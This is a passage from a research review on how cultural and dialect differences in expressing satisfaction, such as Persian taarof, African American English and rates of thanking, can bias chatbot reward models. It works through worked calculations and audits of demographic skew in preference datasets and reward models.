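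Where taarof was appropriate, the models responded correctly in only 34% to 42% of scenarios, compared with 76% to 93% where directness was appropriate. In the taarof scenarios, native Persian speakers scored 82%, heritage speakers 60%, and non-Iranians 42%, although each group had only 11 people.

Literal reading explains only some of these failures. In 44% of the taarof scenarios, the model had to start the ritual itself, so there was no polite formula to misread. In the others, it had to recognize or return someone else's politeness. Accepting an offer without first refusing was one of the most common mistakes, as one would expect if the model took the offer literally.

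An ordinary politeness classifier made by Intel rated 84.5% of Llama 3's responses as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. People can also mistake warmth for hostility. When a host in one scenario pressed chocolate on a guest and said, "I won't take no for an answer", a non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" A satisfaction classifier could make the same mistake and label ritual insistence as anger.

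The models seem to have learned more about taarof than their English responses showed. When the same scenarios were in Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 37% to 69%, and the other four models' scores rose by 11 to 33 percentage points. It is not known whether an English satisfaction rubric makes a classifier read Persian messages more literally, but this would be easy to test.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that training Llama 3 on examples of good and bad responses also helped, raising its score on unseen taarof scenarios from 37% to 79%, close to the level of native speakers. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better without special training. The benchmark tests how models respond in a role-play, not how they label satisfaction, and it doesn't show how often Iranians use taarof with a chatbot.

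### Which satisfaction labels assume a style

The nine satisfaction labels in *WildFeedback* describe things that satisfied users do, but some of them are based on a particular way of showing approval. This conclusion comes from reading the label definitions. How often each label fails in a given culture is unknown.

Praise, the most common label, depends heavily on style because it covers enthusiastic words, such as "excellent", and emojis. Someone who writes "that works" may be just as pleased without using either. A classifier with the biases that Dorn and colleagues found could also mistake emphatic praise in AAE for anger if it includes swearing. Gratitude depends on whether people consider thanks appropriate, and on whether the classifier recognizes forms such as the Japanese *sumimasen*, which can also be an apology. Positive closure requires the user to end the conversation in a friendly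 way instead of just leaving.

Joking is easy to misread across dialects. Among African Americans, "You're a fool" often signals play, but White readers may take it as an insult, according to research that Dorn and colleagues cite. If a user teased a chatbot this way, software could label the message as criticism instead of humor. The chatbot's reply would then lose a positive label and get a negative one, and both errors would push the reward model to score it too low.

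Sharing personal details is a weak sign of satisfaction in any culture. A user with a medical question may have to reveal something private to get a useful answer, and another may never disclose anything to company-controlled software. If Japanese users disclose less to chatbots, as the research on self-disclosure might suggest, they would receive this label less often even when equally satisfied. Still, humor and personal details together made up less than 6% of the satisfaction labels that human annotators assigned, so problems with praise and gratitude would probably matter more.

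Learning, acknowledgment and compliance depend less on enthusiasm, but they aren't neutral. Learning counts only if the user mentions it. "I see" may express agreement or show only that the user has read the answer. A user might follow a chatbot's advice because it was good, or because questioning an apparent expert seemed rude.

The label "getting there", for partly satisfied users, could directly raise a response's reward when the user is polite. A user who writes "This is too chatty" and one who writes "Nice start, let's make it more formal" want the same change to a condolence letter, but the classifier could label the blunt user as dissatisfied and the tactful one as "getting there".

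## When differences in expression distort the reward

When groups express satisfaction differently, a reward model may prefer the wrong answer, or the differences may cancel out. We can calculate which will happen with a simple model of thanking. The figures for groups A and B in this section are invented for illustration.

### A model of thanking

Let s(g, y) be the chance that answer y satisfies a user from group g. Let e(g) be the group's expression rate, here the share of satisfied users who say thank you. Then

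P(thanks | g, y) = e(g) × s(g, y)

The formula assumes that only satisfied users say thank you, that software recognizes every thank-you, and that how likely a satisfied user is to say it depends on the user's group and not on the answer.

Suppose the chatbot can write either an effusive condolence letter or a restrained one. Groups A and B are the same size and see each letter equally often. Satisfied users say thank you 14% of the time in group A and 2% in group B.

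| | Effusive letter | Restrained letter |
|---|---|---|
| A satisfied | 80% | 50% |
| B satisfied | 50% | 80% |
| Average satisfied | 65% | 65% |
| A says thanks | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| B says thanks | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Average thanks | 6.1% | 4.3% |

The letters satisfy equally many people, but a reward model that can't tell the groups apart will learn that the effusive one is better. A group's influence is proportional to its share of the traffic multiplied by its expression rate, so A's taste counts seven times as much as B's, although nobody chose that weighting. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that a single policy for people with different tastes should normally maximize their average reward, since weighting people unequally needs a strong justification.

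The effusive letter receives more thanks than the restrained one when a × 14% is greater than (1 − a) × 2%, where a is A's share of the traffic. This happens when A exceeds 12.5% of the traffic. At 20%, for example, the effusive letter receives more thanks (3.0% against 2.7%) even though it satisfies 56% of all users and the restrained one satisfies 74%. Collecting more conversations would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

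The threshold depends on the sevenfold difference in thanking. That is close to the ratio between English and Polish speakers in the video recordings of everyday favors, but nobody has measured it in chat logs. With a twofold difference, A would need a third of the traffic to win. The calculation also assumes the two preferences are equally strong.

People within a group differ too, and a more general formula allows for this:

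thanks for y = (average e) × (average s for y) + covariance of e and s for y

The covariance is positive when people who like an answer also tend to say thank you readily. In the example, the product of the averages is 8% × 65% = 5.2% for both letters. The covariance adds 0.9 points to the effusive letter and subtracts 0.9 points from the restrained one. Differences in expression therefore distort the ranking only if they correlate with differences in taste. If talkative and quiet users like the same things, the only effect is fewer labels.

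It is uncertain whether culture creates much of this covariance. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated the rating habits of 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset in which participants from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Of six characteristics, including region and fluency in English, only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's baseline scores. However, researchers asked these people for scores, and unprompted thanks could vary more between cultures.

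The covariance also creates a problem for Wang and colleagues' method of correcting for silent users. The method treats liking an answer and tending to react as independent once the request and the answer are known. In the example they aren't, because A's users are more likely both to like the effusive letter and to react to it. Unless something in the conversation identifies the group, the method can't be relied on to remove the bias.

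### When the difference cancels

In the simplest case, all satisfied users express satisfaction at the same rate. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data in which some good examples are labeled and the rest are not. If every good example is equally likely to be labeled, a model that treats all unlabeled examples as bad will score every example too low but still rank them correctly. If all satisfied users said thank you 8% of the time, both letters would earn thanks 5.2% of the time. However, *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that real datasets often violate this condition of equal likelihood.

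The ranking is also correct if both groups prefer the same letter and each letter reaches the same mix of users, however much the groups' expression rates differ. If the mix differs, the letter that goes mostly to group A will look better.

A reward model can also rank the letters correctly if it can infer the user's group from the request, perhaps from the language. Its scores are then 11.2% and 7.0% for A and 1.0% and 1.6% for B, so each group's preferred letter ranks first. But the gap between the scores is 0.042 for A and only 0.006 for B, and this difference affects how far training moves the policy.

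Developers usually reward high scores while penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point. As Shirali and colleagues explain, the best policy under these conditions is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀(y) is the starting policy's chance of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap / β). Suppose the policy starts by writing each letter half the time and β is 0.02. After training, A's users get the letter they prefer 89% of the time and B's users only 57%. Satisfaction rises from 65% to 77% in A but only to 67% in B.

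The gaps become nearly equal if the developer uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), as the reward instead of the probability p. A pointwise model already computes the log-odds, u, before converting them into a probability. The table uses a larger β for log-odds because the scores are larger.

| Reward | A's gap | B's gap | A gets preferred letter | B gets preferred letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, β = 0.02 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 89% | 57% |
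| Log-odds, β = 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 89% | 87% |

This works because thanks are rare. For small p, the log-odds are close to ln p, which here equals ln e(g) + ln s(g, y). The expression-rate term, ln e(g), is the same for both letters, so subtracting one score from the other removes it.

Log-odds can't help a model that pools the groups, though, because 6.1% is more than 4.3% on any increasing scale. When thanks are rare, log-odds also measure proportional gains, so raising satisfaction from 10% to 20% counts for more than raising it from 50% to 80%, which a developer may not want.

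The mix of training examples also affects the probability gaps. Han and colleagues trained on a sample with far more hearts than ordinary use produces. Suppose a developer raises the share of thanked answers in a similar way, by keeping all of them and a random tenth of the others. The gaps become 0.128 for A and 0.048 for B, so A's advantage falls from sevenfold to less than threefold. The log-odds gaps don't change.

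The choice of training algorithm can have an even larger effect. In GRPO, a popular method, the policy writes several answers to each request, and the algorithm subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. B's low expression rate shrinks the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the division cancels the shrinkage. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the result depends only on which one has the higher reward.

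However, a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard requests, and omitting it removes that bias. A developer who switches to Dr. GRPO to fix this unrelated problem could unintentionally reduce B's influence.

Even after the division, B's preference is easier to override when thanks are only one part of the reward. If another part favored the opposite letter by 0.01, it would reverse B's gap of 0.006 but not A's of 0.042.

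Some experimental evidence suggests that the size of rewards matters, not just their order. Raj's correction for raters' habits did not change the model's accuracy at choosing between two answers. But in a test with PPO, another common training algorithm, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy had drifted far enough from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not.

B's ranking is also harder to learn. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the letters at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 730 conversations per letter from A and about 5,600 from B. If B is a small language community, it may not produce that many conversations.

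Comparisons can also cancel a person's general enthusiasm, but only if the same person judges both answers. If a developer instead paired an answer that one user gave thanks for with an answer that another user didn't, the bias would remain. In the pooled example, the effusive letter would win 59% of such pairs. Even when the same person judges both answers, the results can favor a group that makes more comparisons. If A's users compared letters seven times as often as B's, and everyone chose their group's preferred letter, the effusive one would win 87.5% of the time.

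### When developers drop silent turns

The calculations so far treat silence as a negative label. Peng and colleagues instead discard most neutral turns, which makes complaints as important as thanks. Suppose that in both groups a chatbot satisfies 80% of users and 30% of dissatisfied users complain, while the expression rates for thanks are still 14% and 2%.

| | Thanks | Complaints | Positive share of labels |
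|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 11.2% | 6.0% | 65% |
| Group B | 1.6% | 6.0% | 21% |

The groups are equally satisfied, but their labels now look very different. If the chatbot satisfied only 36% of A's users, A's labels would look as bad as B's.

If c(g) is the share of dissatisfied users who complain, then

positive labels / negative labels = [s / (1 − s)] × [e(g) / c(g)]

The distortion comes from the ratio of e to c, not from reticence itself. If B's dissatisfied users also complained a seventh as often as A's (about 4.3% of the time), B's positive share would be 65%, the same as A's. B would have less influence because it supplied fewer labels, but it wouldn't look less satisfied. The large gap in the example depends on B's users withholding thanks but not complaints. A group whose users said thank you as often as A's but complained only 5% of the time would look too satisfied, with 92%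 of its labels positive.

A low positive share doesn't necessarily harm B's users. If the reward model lowers its score equally for every answer to a certain kind of request, the policy doesn't change, because it depends only on score gaps between answers to the same request. The harm occurs when the model associates the low score with a feature of the answer.

Suppose restrained and effusive letters each satisfy 80% of users in both groups, but 80% of the restrained letters go to B and 80% of the effusive ones go to A, perhaps because the chatbot imitates the formality of each request. The positive share would be 61% for effusive letters and 37% for restrained ones. A reward model that ignored the user's group would learn to penalize restraint, even though users were equally satisfied with both styles.

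The same distortion can affect topics when the policy has some choice about what to mention. For example, a user might ask for a dinner suggestion without naming a cuisine. If B's users discuss a certain dish more than A's users do, that dish will appear in conversations with fewer positive labels, and the reward model may score suggestions of it too low. It is conjecture that real reward models learn such associations from thanks and complaints.

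A lower score for a whole topic does matter when developers compare scores across conversations, for instance to decide which ones to train on. Even if satisfaction were 80% in every topic, a topic whose users are 90% A would have 63% positive labels, and one whose users are 90% B would have 30%. A developer who kept only the higher-scoring topic would remove most of B's conversations.

These penalties disappear if the reward model can identify the group and uses log-odds. In the original example, where one letter satisfies 80% of a group and the other 50%, both groups would have a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. Unlike the earlier result for thanks alone, this one is exact and doesn't require thanks to be rare. It assumes that the readiness to thank or complain stays the same for both letters.

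### When software misreads the signs

Now suppose that every satisfied user shows approval and no dissatisfied user does, so that all the errors come from the software. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of approving remarks that the software recognizes. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of other remarks that it wrongly labels as approving. If a share q of remarks show approval, the recorded share is

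TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q) = (TPR − FPR) × q + FPR

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) gives a short derivation. The false positive rate (FPR) at the end of the formula raises every answer's score equally, so it doesn't change the gap between two answers. The factor in brackets shrinks that gap.

False positives, which count dissatisfied users as satisfied, shrink the gap between a better and a worse answer's scores because they raise the worse answer's score more. With a false positive rate of 20%, an answer that satisfies half its users gains 10 percentage points, while one that satisfies 80% gains only 4.

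Suppose the software has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% for A, but 60% and 20% for B. The factors are 0.85 and 0.40, so each group's true preference of 30 points shrinks to 25.5 points in A's labels and 12 in B's. If the developer pools equal numbers from both groups, the effusive letter scores about 57% and the restrained one 50%, even though the groups express themselves equally often.

The same formula works for complaints, with the labels reversed. Emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger more often in AAE tweets. If a satisfaction classifier made the same mistake with complaints, a real difference between two answers would look smaller in AAE speakers' labels, unless the classifier also recognized their real complaints more often.

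Even a classifier that treats both groups alike can harm the group that expresses thanks less often, because false positives make up a larger share of recorded thanks when real thanks are rare. With the earlier expression rates of 14% for A and 2% for B, suppose the classifier recognizes 90% of thanks and wrongly finds thanks in 1% of other messages in both groups. Between 41% and 52% of B's recorded thanks would then be false, depending on the letter, compared with 8% to 13% of A's.

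These errors would undo much of the benefit of using log-odds. A's gap would fall from 0.52 to 0.46 and B's from 0.48 to 0.25. With β at 0.25, A's users would get their preferred letter 86% of the time and B's users 73%. Equal error rates across groups are therefore not enough to show that a classifier treats the groups equally.

Within one group, misreading doesn't change which answer ranks first as long as the error rates are constant and TPR is greater than FPR. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove that the order also stays the same under some errors that vary between examples, such as when software makes most of its mistakes on borderline cases. But *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) points out that if error rates can vary freely from one search query to the next,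 the labels may favor the worse of two ranking models. The same could happen with a chatbot if different groups ask about different things and software misreads some groups more than others.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. A user's group and their readiness to say thank you are both hidden context if the conversation doesn't reveal them.

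Their main result is that when a developer pools comparisons from people with different tastes and fits the usual Bradley–Terry model, the rewards rank answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer, so it doesn't reflect how much people benefit from the answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. In this example with invented point values, information about the grant is worth 10 points to each low-income student and nothing to the others, while other content is worth 1 point to each high-income student and nothing to the rest. The grant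 information has the higher average value, 2 points against 0.8, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Training on single reactions could avoid this problem. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe an earlier result that if people vote for an option with a probability equal to its value to them, the number of votes is an unbiased estimate of its total value. Thanks would work similarly if every student had a 1% chance of saying thank you for each point of value. The grant information would then earn thanks 2% of the time and the other content 0.8%, which ranks them correctly.

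Unequal expression rates can reverse this result. If low-income students said thank you a quarter as often for the same benefit, the grant information would receive thanks only 0.5% of the time and lose again. Comparisons remove differences in enthusiasm but lose information about how much people benefit. Counting thanks can keep some of that information but gives more weight to people who express themselves readily.

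A Borda count can also favor a compromise over options with a higher average reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths. One group strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But the medium summary wins the Borda count because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons.

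The result can also depend on which other answers people see. In another of their examples, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, comparisons rank answers in the same order as their average value if individual deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. This condition fails when one answer divides people and another doesn't, as with the grant information. Gölz and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the loss from standard training can grow exponentially as people become more consistent in choosing what they value more. This is a mathematical limit and doesn't estimate the loss in real chatbots.

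Weighting the comparisons differently in training can help with some of these problems. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that a suitable weighting makes the rewards agree with majority preferences when those preferences form a consistent ranking. But the majority would still vote against the grant information.

### Why thanks alone can't separate reserve from dissatisfaction

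Suppose a developer has unlimited data from B and sees thanks after 1.0% of effusive letters and 1.6% of restrained ones. Effusive letters might satisfy 50% of B's users and restrained ones 80%, with satisfied users saying thank you 2% of the time. But the data would be the same if the letters satisfied only 25% and 40%, and satisfied users said thank you 4% of the time. The restrained letter is 1.6 times as likely to satisfy in either case, so the developer can tell which letter B prefers but not how well the chatbot serves B.

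Researchers who design psychological tests face the same problem. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that a group can answer a test question differently because it has more or less of the trait, or because the question works differently for that group. Measurement invariance, which here means that equally satisfied people show the same signs of satisfaction, would rule out the second explanation.

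In one standard model, the log-odds of a positive response are

a × θ + d + δ

Here θ is the person's level of the trait, a is how strongly the response depends on θ, d is how common the response is in a reference group, and δ is how much the other group differs from d. If θ is felt satisfaction, a lower δ means that the other group gives the response less often when equally satisfied. The problem is that every prediction stays the same if we add some amount to θ for everyone in that group and subtract a times that amount from δ.

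Wallin and Huang call the bias uniform if the difference in log-odds is the same at every level of the trait. The difference in thanking between A and B is almost uniform, at 2.05 when an answer satisfies 80% of users and 2.01 when it satisfies 50%. The difference in the misreading example is not uniform, at 0.91 and 0.31, because software errors also weaken the connection between satisfaction and the label. A single adjustment for each group would roughly correct the difference in thanking but not the misreading.

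Researchers can separate the two explanations with an "anchor", a question that works the same way in both groups. For a chatbot, the anchor would be a sign of satisfaction that doesn't depend on a group's manners. A bad anchor can be worse than none. In Wallin and Huang's example, three of five questions are fair and the other two are biased by 0.6 and 0.8. If researchers use the most biased question as the anchor, the three fair ones appear biased by −0.8, and the group's average trait appears 0.8 higher than it is. The model fits the data exactly as well as before, so researchers can't detect the mistake from the data.

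Some methods work without a known anchor by assuming that most questions are fair. That assumption is risky for chat logs because thanks, praise and friendly goodbyes may all depend on the same politeness norm. If most of the signs share a bias, such a method could treat them as normal and identify the fair ones as biased.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the idea to annotators, who may understand "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Annotators who disagree can seem to have different preferences when they are judging different things. Asking the same people again wouldn't reveal this, because each could give the same answer every time. Checking for consistency would also miss reticence, because a satisfied user may never say thank you.

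## Demographic skew found in preference data and reward models

Differences in how readily people express satisfaction matter much more if people also prefer different answers. Chat logs are poor evidence of whether they do, because they include only the preferences people voice. Researchers can learn more by asking people which answers they prefer. Several teams have audited the resulting data and the reward models that developers train on it.

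### Who supplies the preferences

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, mostly on the preferences of English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, according to Ryan, Held and Yang's *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). OpenAI published its annotators' demographics, but most teams that have collected human preferences since then have not.

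Anthropic's widely used dataset from the same year contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The published version doesn't record who made which choice, so nobody can check whether some groups of annotators disagreed with others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares Anthropic's dataset with PRISM, a 2024 dataset from other researchers, and with the paper's own dataset, Community Alignment.

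| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, is another common source of preferences. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the Chatbot Arena data it graded is also effectively English.

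For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries through a website for paid studies. Participants wrote their own requests, received answers from up to four of 21 chatbots, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked everyone for two ordinary conversations, two about their values and two about something controversial. However, all the participants spoke English, and Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65% were white and over 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

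Community Alignment covers more languages, with annotators working in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Many of them judged the same requests, so researchers can see where people disagree. But the annotators came from only five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), none of them in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East.

### How much tastes differ

In PRISM, the chatbots' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, a Llama model dropped seven places among participants from Asia, a Mistral model gained seven among those from Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 dropped four among Americans. Some of these shifts are probably noise, since the chatbot that came first among the top ten also varied between random samples of 100 participants.

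People from different regions also brought up different subjects. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more than people from any other region. A chatbot could therefore score lower in a region just because it handled the topics raised there badly. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of ordinary, values-related and controversial conversations from each person. They also found groups of people who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, but preferred different answers.

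Another of their experiments used ratings from PRISM's American sample to simulate letting a small group choose one chatbot for everybody. When 100 men chose, the result tended to be worse for the population as a whole than when 100 representative people chose. When 100 white participants chose, non-white participants were worse off than with a representative group, but average satisfaction across the population tended to be higher, so a developer who tracked only the average would have seen an improvement.

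No single choice of chatbot could have pleased most people, since even the most popular one came first only 45% of the time when participants saw it alongside others.

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement about values by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, each with four possible answers. Three of the answers differed along a known dimension of values. For example, one might appeal to religion and tradition, another might use secular reasoning, and the third might balance the two. People within every country disagreed widely.

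When researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models in English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular reasoning and self-expression. The models' range of values covered only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The uniformity of models' answers limits what any preference data can reveal. Four answers drawn from a typical model have only a 15% chance of including at least one that expresses traditional values. A religious user who would prefer a condolence letter that mentions faith can't choose one if all four letters are secular. Asking a model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

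To test how much this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge pick the answer closer to a given set of values, then tried to teach a model those values from the judge's choices. With PRISM's original answers, the trained models beat the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied answers, models whose training adjusted their parameters won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge graded the results, so the exact percentages depend on how it interprets each value, but it was used the same way in both conditions.

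### Whose opinions the models match

The best-known audit of opinions, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared language models' answers to US opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or please people, were closest to groups such as moderates and people with lower incomes. Models with human-feedback training were closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The comparison can't establish that the annotators' opinions caused this difference, because those models also go through other training that base models don't.

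Later work on reward models found a different pattern. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven reward models the same kind of poll question paired with each possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to each group's actual answers.

The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. The groups ranked in a similar order across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

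The reward models may not favor Southern opinions, because a model that scores all the possible answers about equally will most closely match whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever that group thinks. This explanation is conjecture, but it would account for the close match with people who identified with neither major party. The reward models also date from 2023. For chatbots themselves, the secular lean that Zhang and colleagues found is broadly in line with the 2023 audit.

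Elle also tried specifying which group the reward models should answer for, for example by adding a short description of a person, but this hardly changed their scores. Developers probably can't fix such a skewed reward model just by naming the user's group in the prompt.

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, and the reward model can inherit a skew from that model as well as from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favor different values. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and kept the source and amount of preference data the same. They traced it to the original language models, which had learned it before any preference data was collected.

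Ryan and colleagues separated the effects of different training stages more directly. They tested nine language models on transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to guess the word. Base models guessed correctly only 5% to 8% of the time in all three varieties. After further training, the gap between varieties reached as much as 17.1 percentage points.

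Most of that gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. In one case this step raised accuracy by 36 points for American English, 28 for Nigerian and 20 for Indian. The preference training that followed changed much less. Three of the four finished chatbots also learned from GPT-4's preferences instead of people's, so the demographics of human annotators can't directly explain their results. Recent summaries are sometimes unclear about this. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, cites the study as showing that preference tuning creates disparities between dialects.

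The low baseline also makes the result harder to interpret, because models that nearly always fail have little room to differ. Still, dialect gaps persist in much stronger models. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of a set of reasoning problems in Standard American English (SAE) and 88.0% of the same problems in African American English (AAE).

Ryan and colleagues also found a case in which a reward model's bias didn't reach the chatbot. They gave the Starling reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score 181 countries as answers. It ranked the United States above 99.4% of the others, and its ranking of 21 countries closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 poll (a correlation of 0.93). Yet the chatbot trained with this reward model ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues think the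 bias wasn't passed on because such questions seldom came up in training. A bias about thanks or tone could be harder to avoid, since every answer used in training has a tone.

### Reward models and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of dialect in reward models. It uses RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Removing programming questions left 1,843 examples, nearly all in SAE. Software then translated the requests and answers into AAE using ten rules for grammar and ten for pronunciation-based spelling.

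All 17 reward models in the study became less accurate on the translated text. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost about a seventh of their advantage over guessing.

The errors could have practical consequences. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the wording changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

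Both answers in each pair were in the same dialect, so this test can't detect a general penalty against AAE, which would lower both scores and leave the ranking unchanged. To measure that penalty, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. On the translated data, all 17 models favored SAE, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.68.

A repeat of the comparison used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets in AAE that people had rewritten in SAE. Six models favored SAE, nine favored AAE and two showed no reliable difference. The average effect size was −0.07, slightly in favor of AAE. In nine of the 17 models, a text's score was negatively correlated with how closely it resembled AAE, but this result is harder to interpret because it compares texts about different things.

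These results considerably weaken the claim that reward models disfavor AAE. The study clearly shows only that they disfavor SAE text that software has rewritten as AAE. The software can produce odd results, such as "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model might penalize as a spelling mistake. AAE-speaking students rated similar translations of social media posts highly for preserving meaning (4.69 out of 5) but only moderately for naturalness (3.01).

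The reversal may also have occurred because the reward models preferred original text to rewritten text. The originals were in SAE in the translated data and in AAE in the tweets, so a model with that preference would favor SAE in the first test and AAE in the second. This is conjecture. The tweets also aren't answers to anything, so the researchers had to score them with an empty request. Neither dataset is a good substitute for chatbot answers that AAE speakers wrote themselves.

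Awkward translation might also explain some of the drop in accuracy, but indirect evidence suggests that dialect matters beyond that. *The Dialect Tax* tested language models on solving reasoning problems rather than scoring answers, and found that AAE reduced their accuracy by 3.1 points, while comparison changes such as random typing errors reduced it by at most 1.2.

Mire and colleagues' final test most closely resembles training. They compared the scores of SAE and AAE replies to the same AAE request. All 17 models scored the SAE replies higher, with effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.85. A policy trained on those scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in SAE. The test used only translated text, so the same doubts apply.

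This also might not displease users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE. And a chatbot might answer in SAE anyway. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that SAE was the more predictable continuation of AAE text for all six language models it tested, though one of them, Gemma 3, chose AAE 63% of the time when forced to pick between the two.

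*The Dialect Tax* examines ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Elle paired the SAE and AAE versions of each of 1,200 reasoning problems with the same correct answer and checked whether the score changed with the dialect. The table compares the results with those of Mire and colleagues' two tests.

| Study | Text | Favored SAE | Favored AAE | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
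| Mire and colleagues | Software translations | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues | Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Elle | Reasoning problems | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Which dialect scored higher also depended on the task. On average, the reward models gave higher scores to SAE for programming problems (by 0.43 points) and to AAE for logic (0.08) and planning (0.14), with no reliable difference for math. All these effects were small. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on a base version of Llama scored SAE higher, while the one built on a version already trained to follow instructions scored AAE higher.

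Tests of isolated words gave a different result. Elle had the reward models score words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence that the models favor dialect, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English. But it does suggest that reward models don't penalize AAE vocabulary in every context.

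Even a consistent preference in the reasoning test might not affect the policy, because Elle changed the dialect of the request and kept the answer fixed. A penalty that applies equally to every answer to a request doesn't change what the policy learns.

### What carries over to satisfaction signals

When researchers ask for a preference, every participant gives one. In Wang and colleagues' notation for silent users, this sets T, the tendency to react, to 1 for everybody, so these audits can reveal differences in Y*, what people like, but not in T. The distortion calculated for the two kinds of condolence letter requires differences in both. PRISM and Community Alignment make group differences in Y* plausible, because people want different things from chatbots and some of these differences appear to follow region or demographic group. Neither provides an estimate of how often satisfied people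 in those groups would say thank you.

Several problems with reward models should persist whatever the source of the labels. A reward model trained on users' thanks would still inherit values from the language model it was built on. It would probably also still score conversations in AAE less accurately, adding to any mistakes the satisfaction classifier had already made in classifying AAE speakers' reactions. *Answering in the User's Variety* cites earlier work that found reward models are also weaker outside English, so the same could happen to users who write in other languages.

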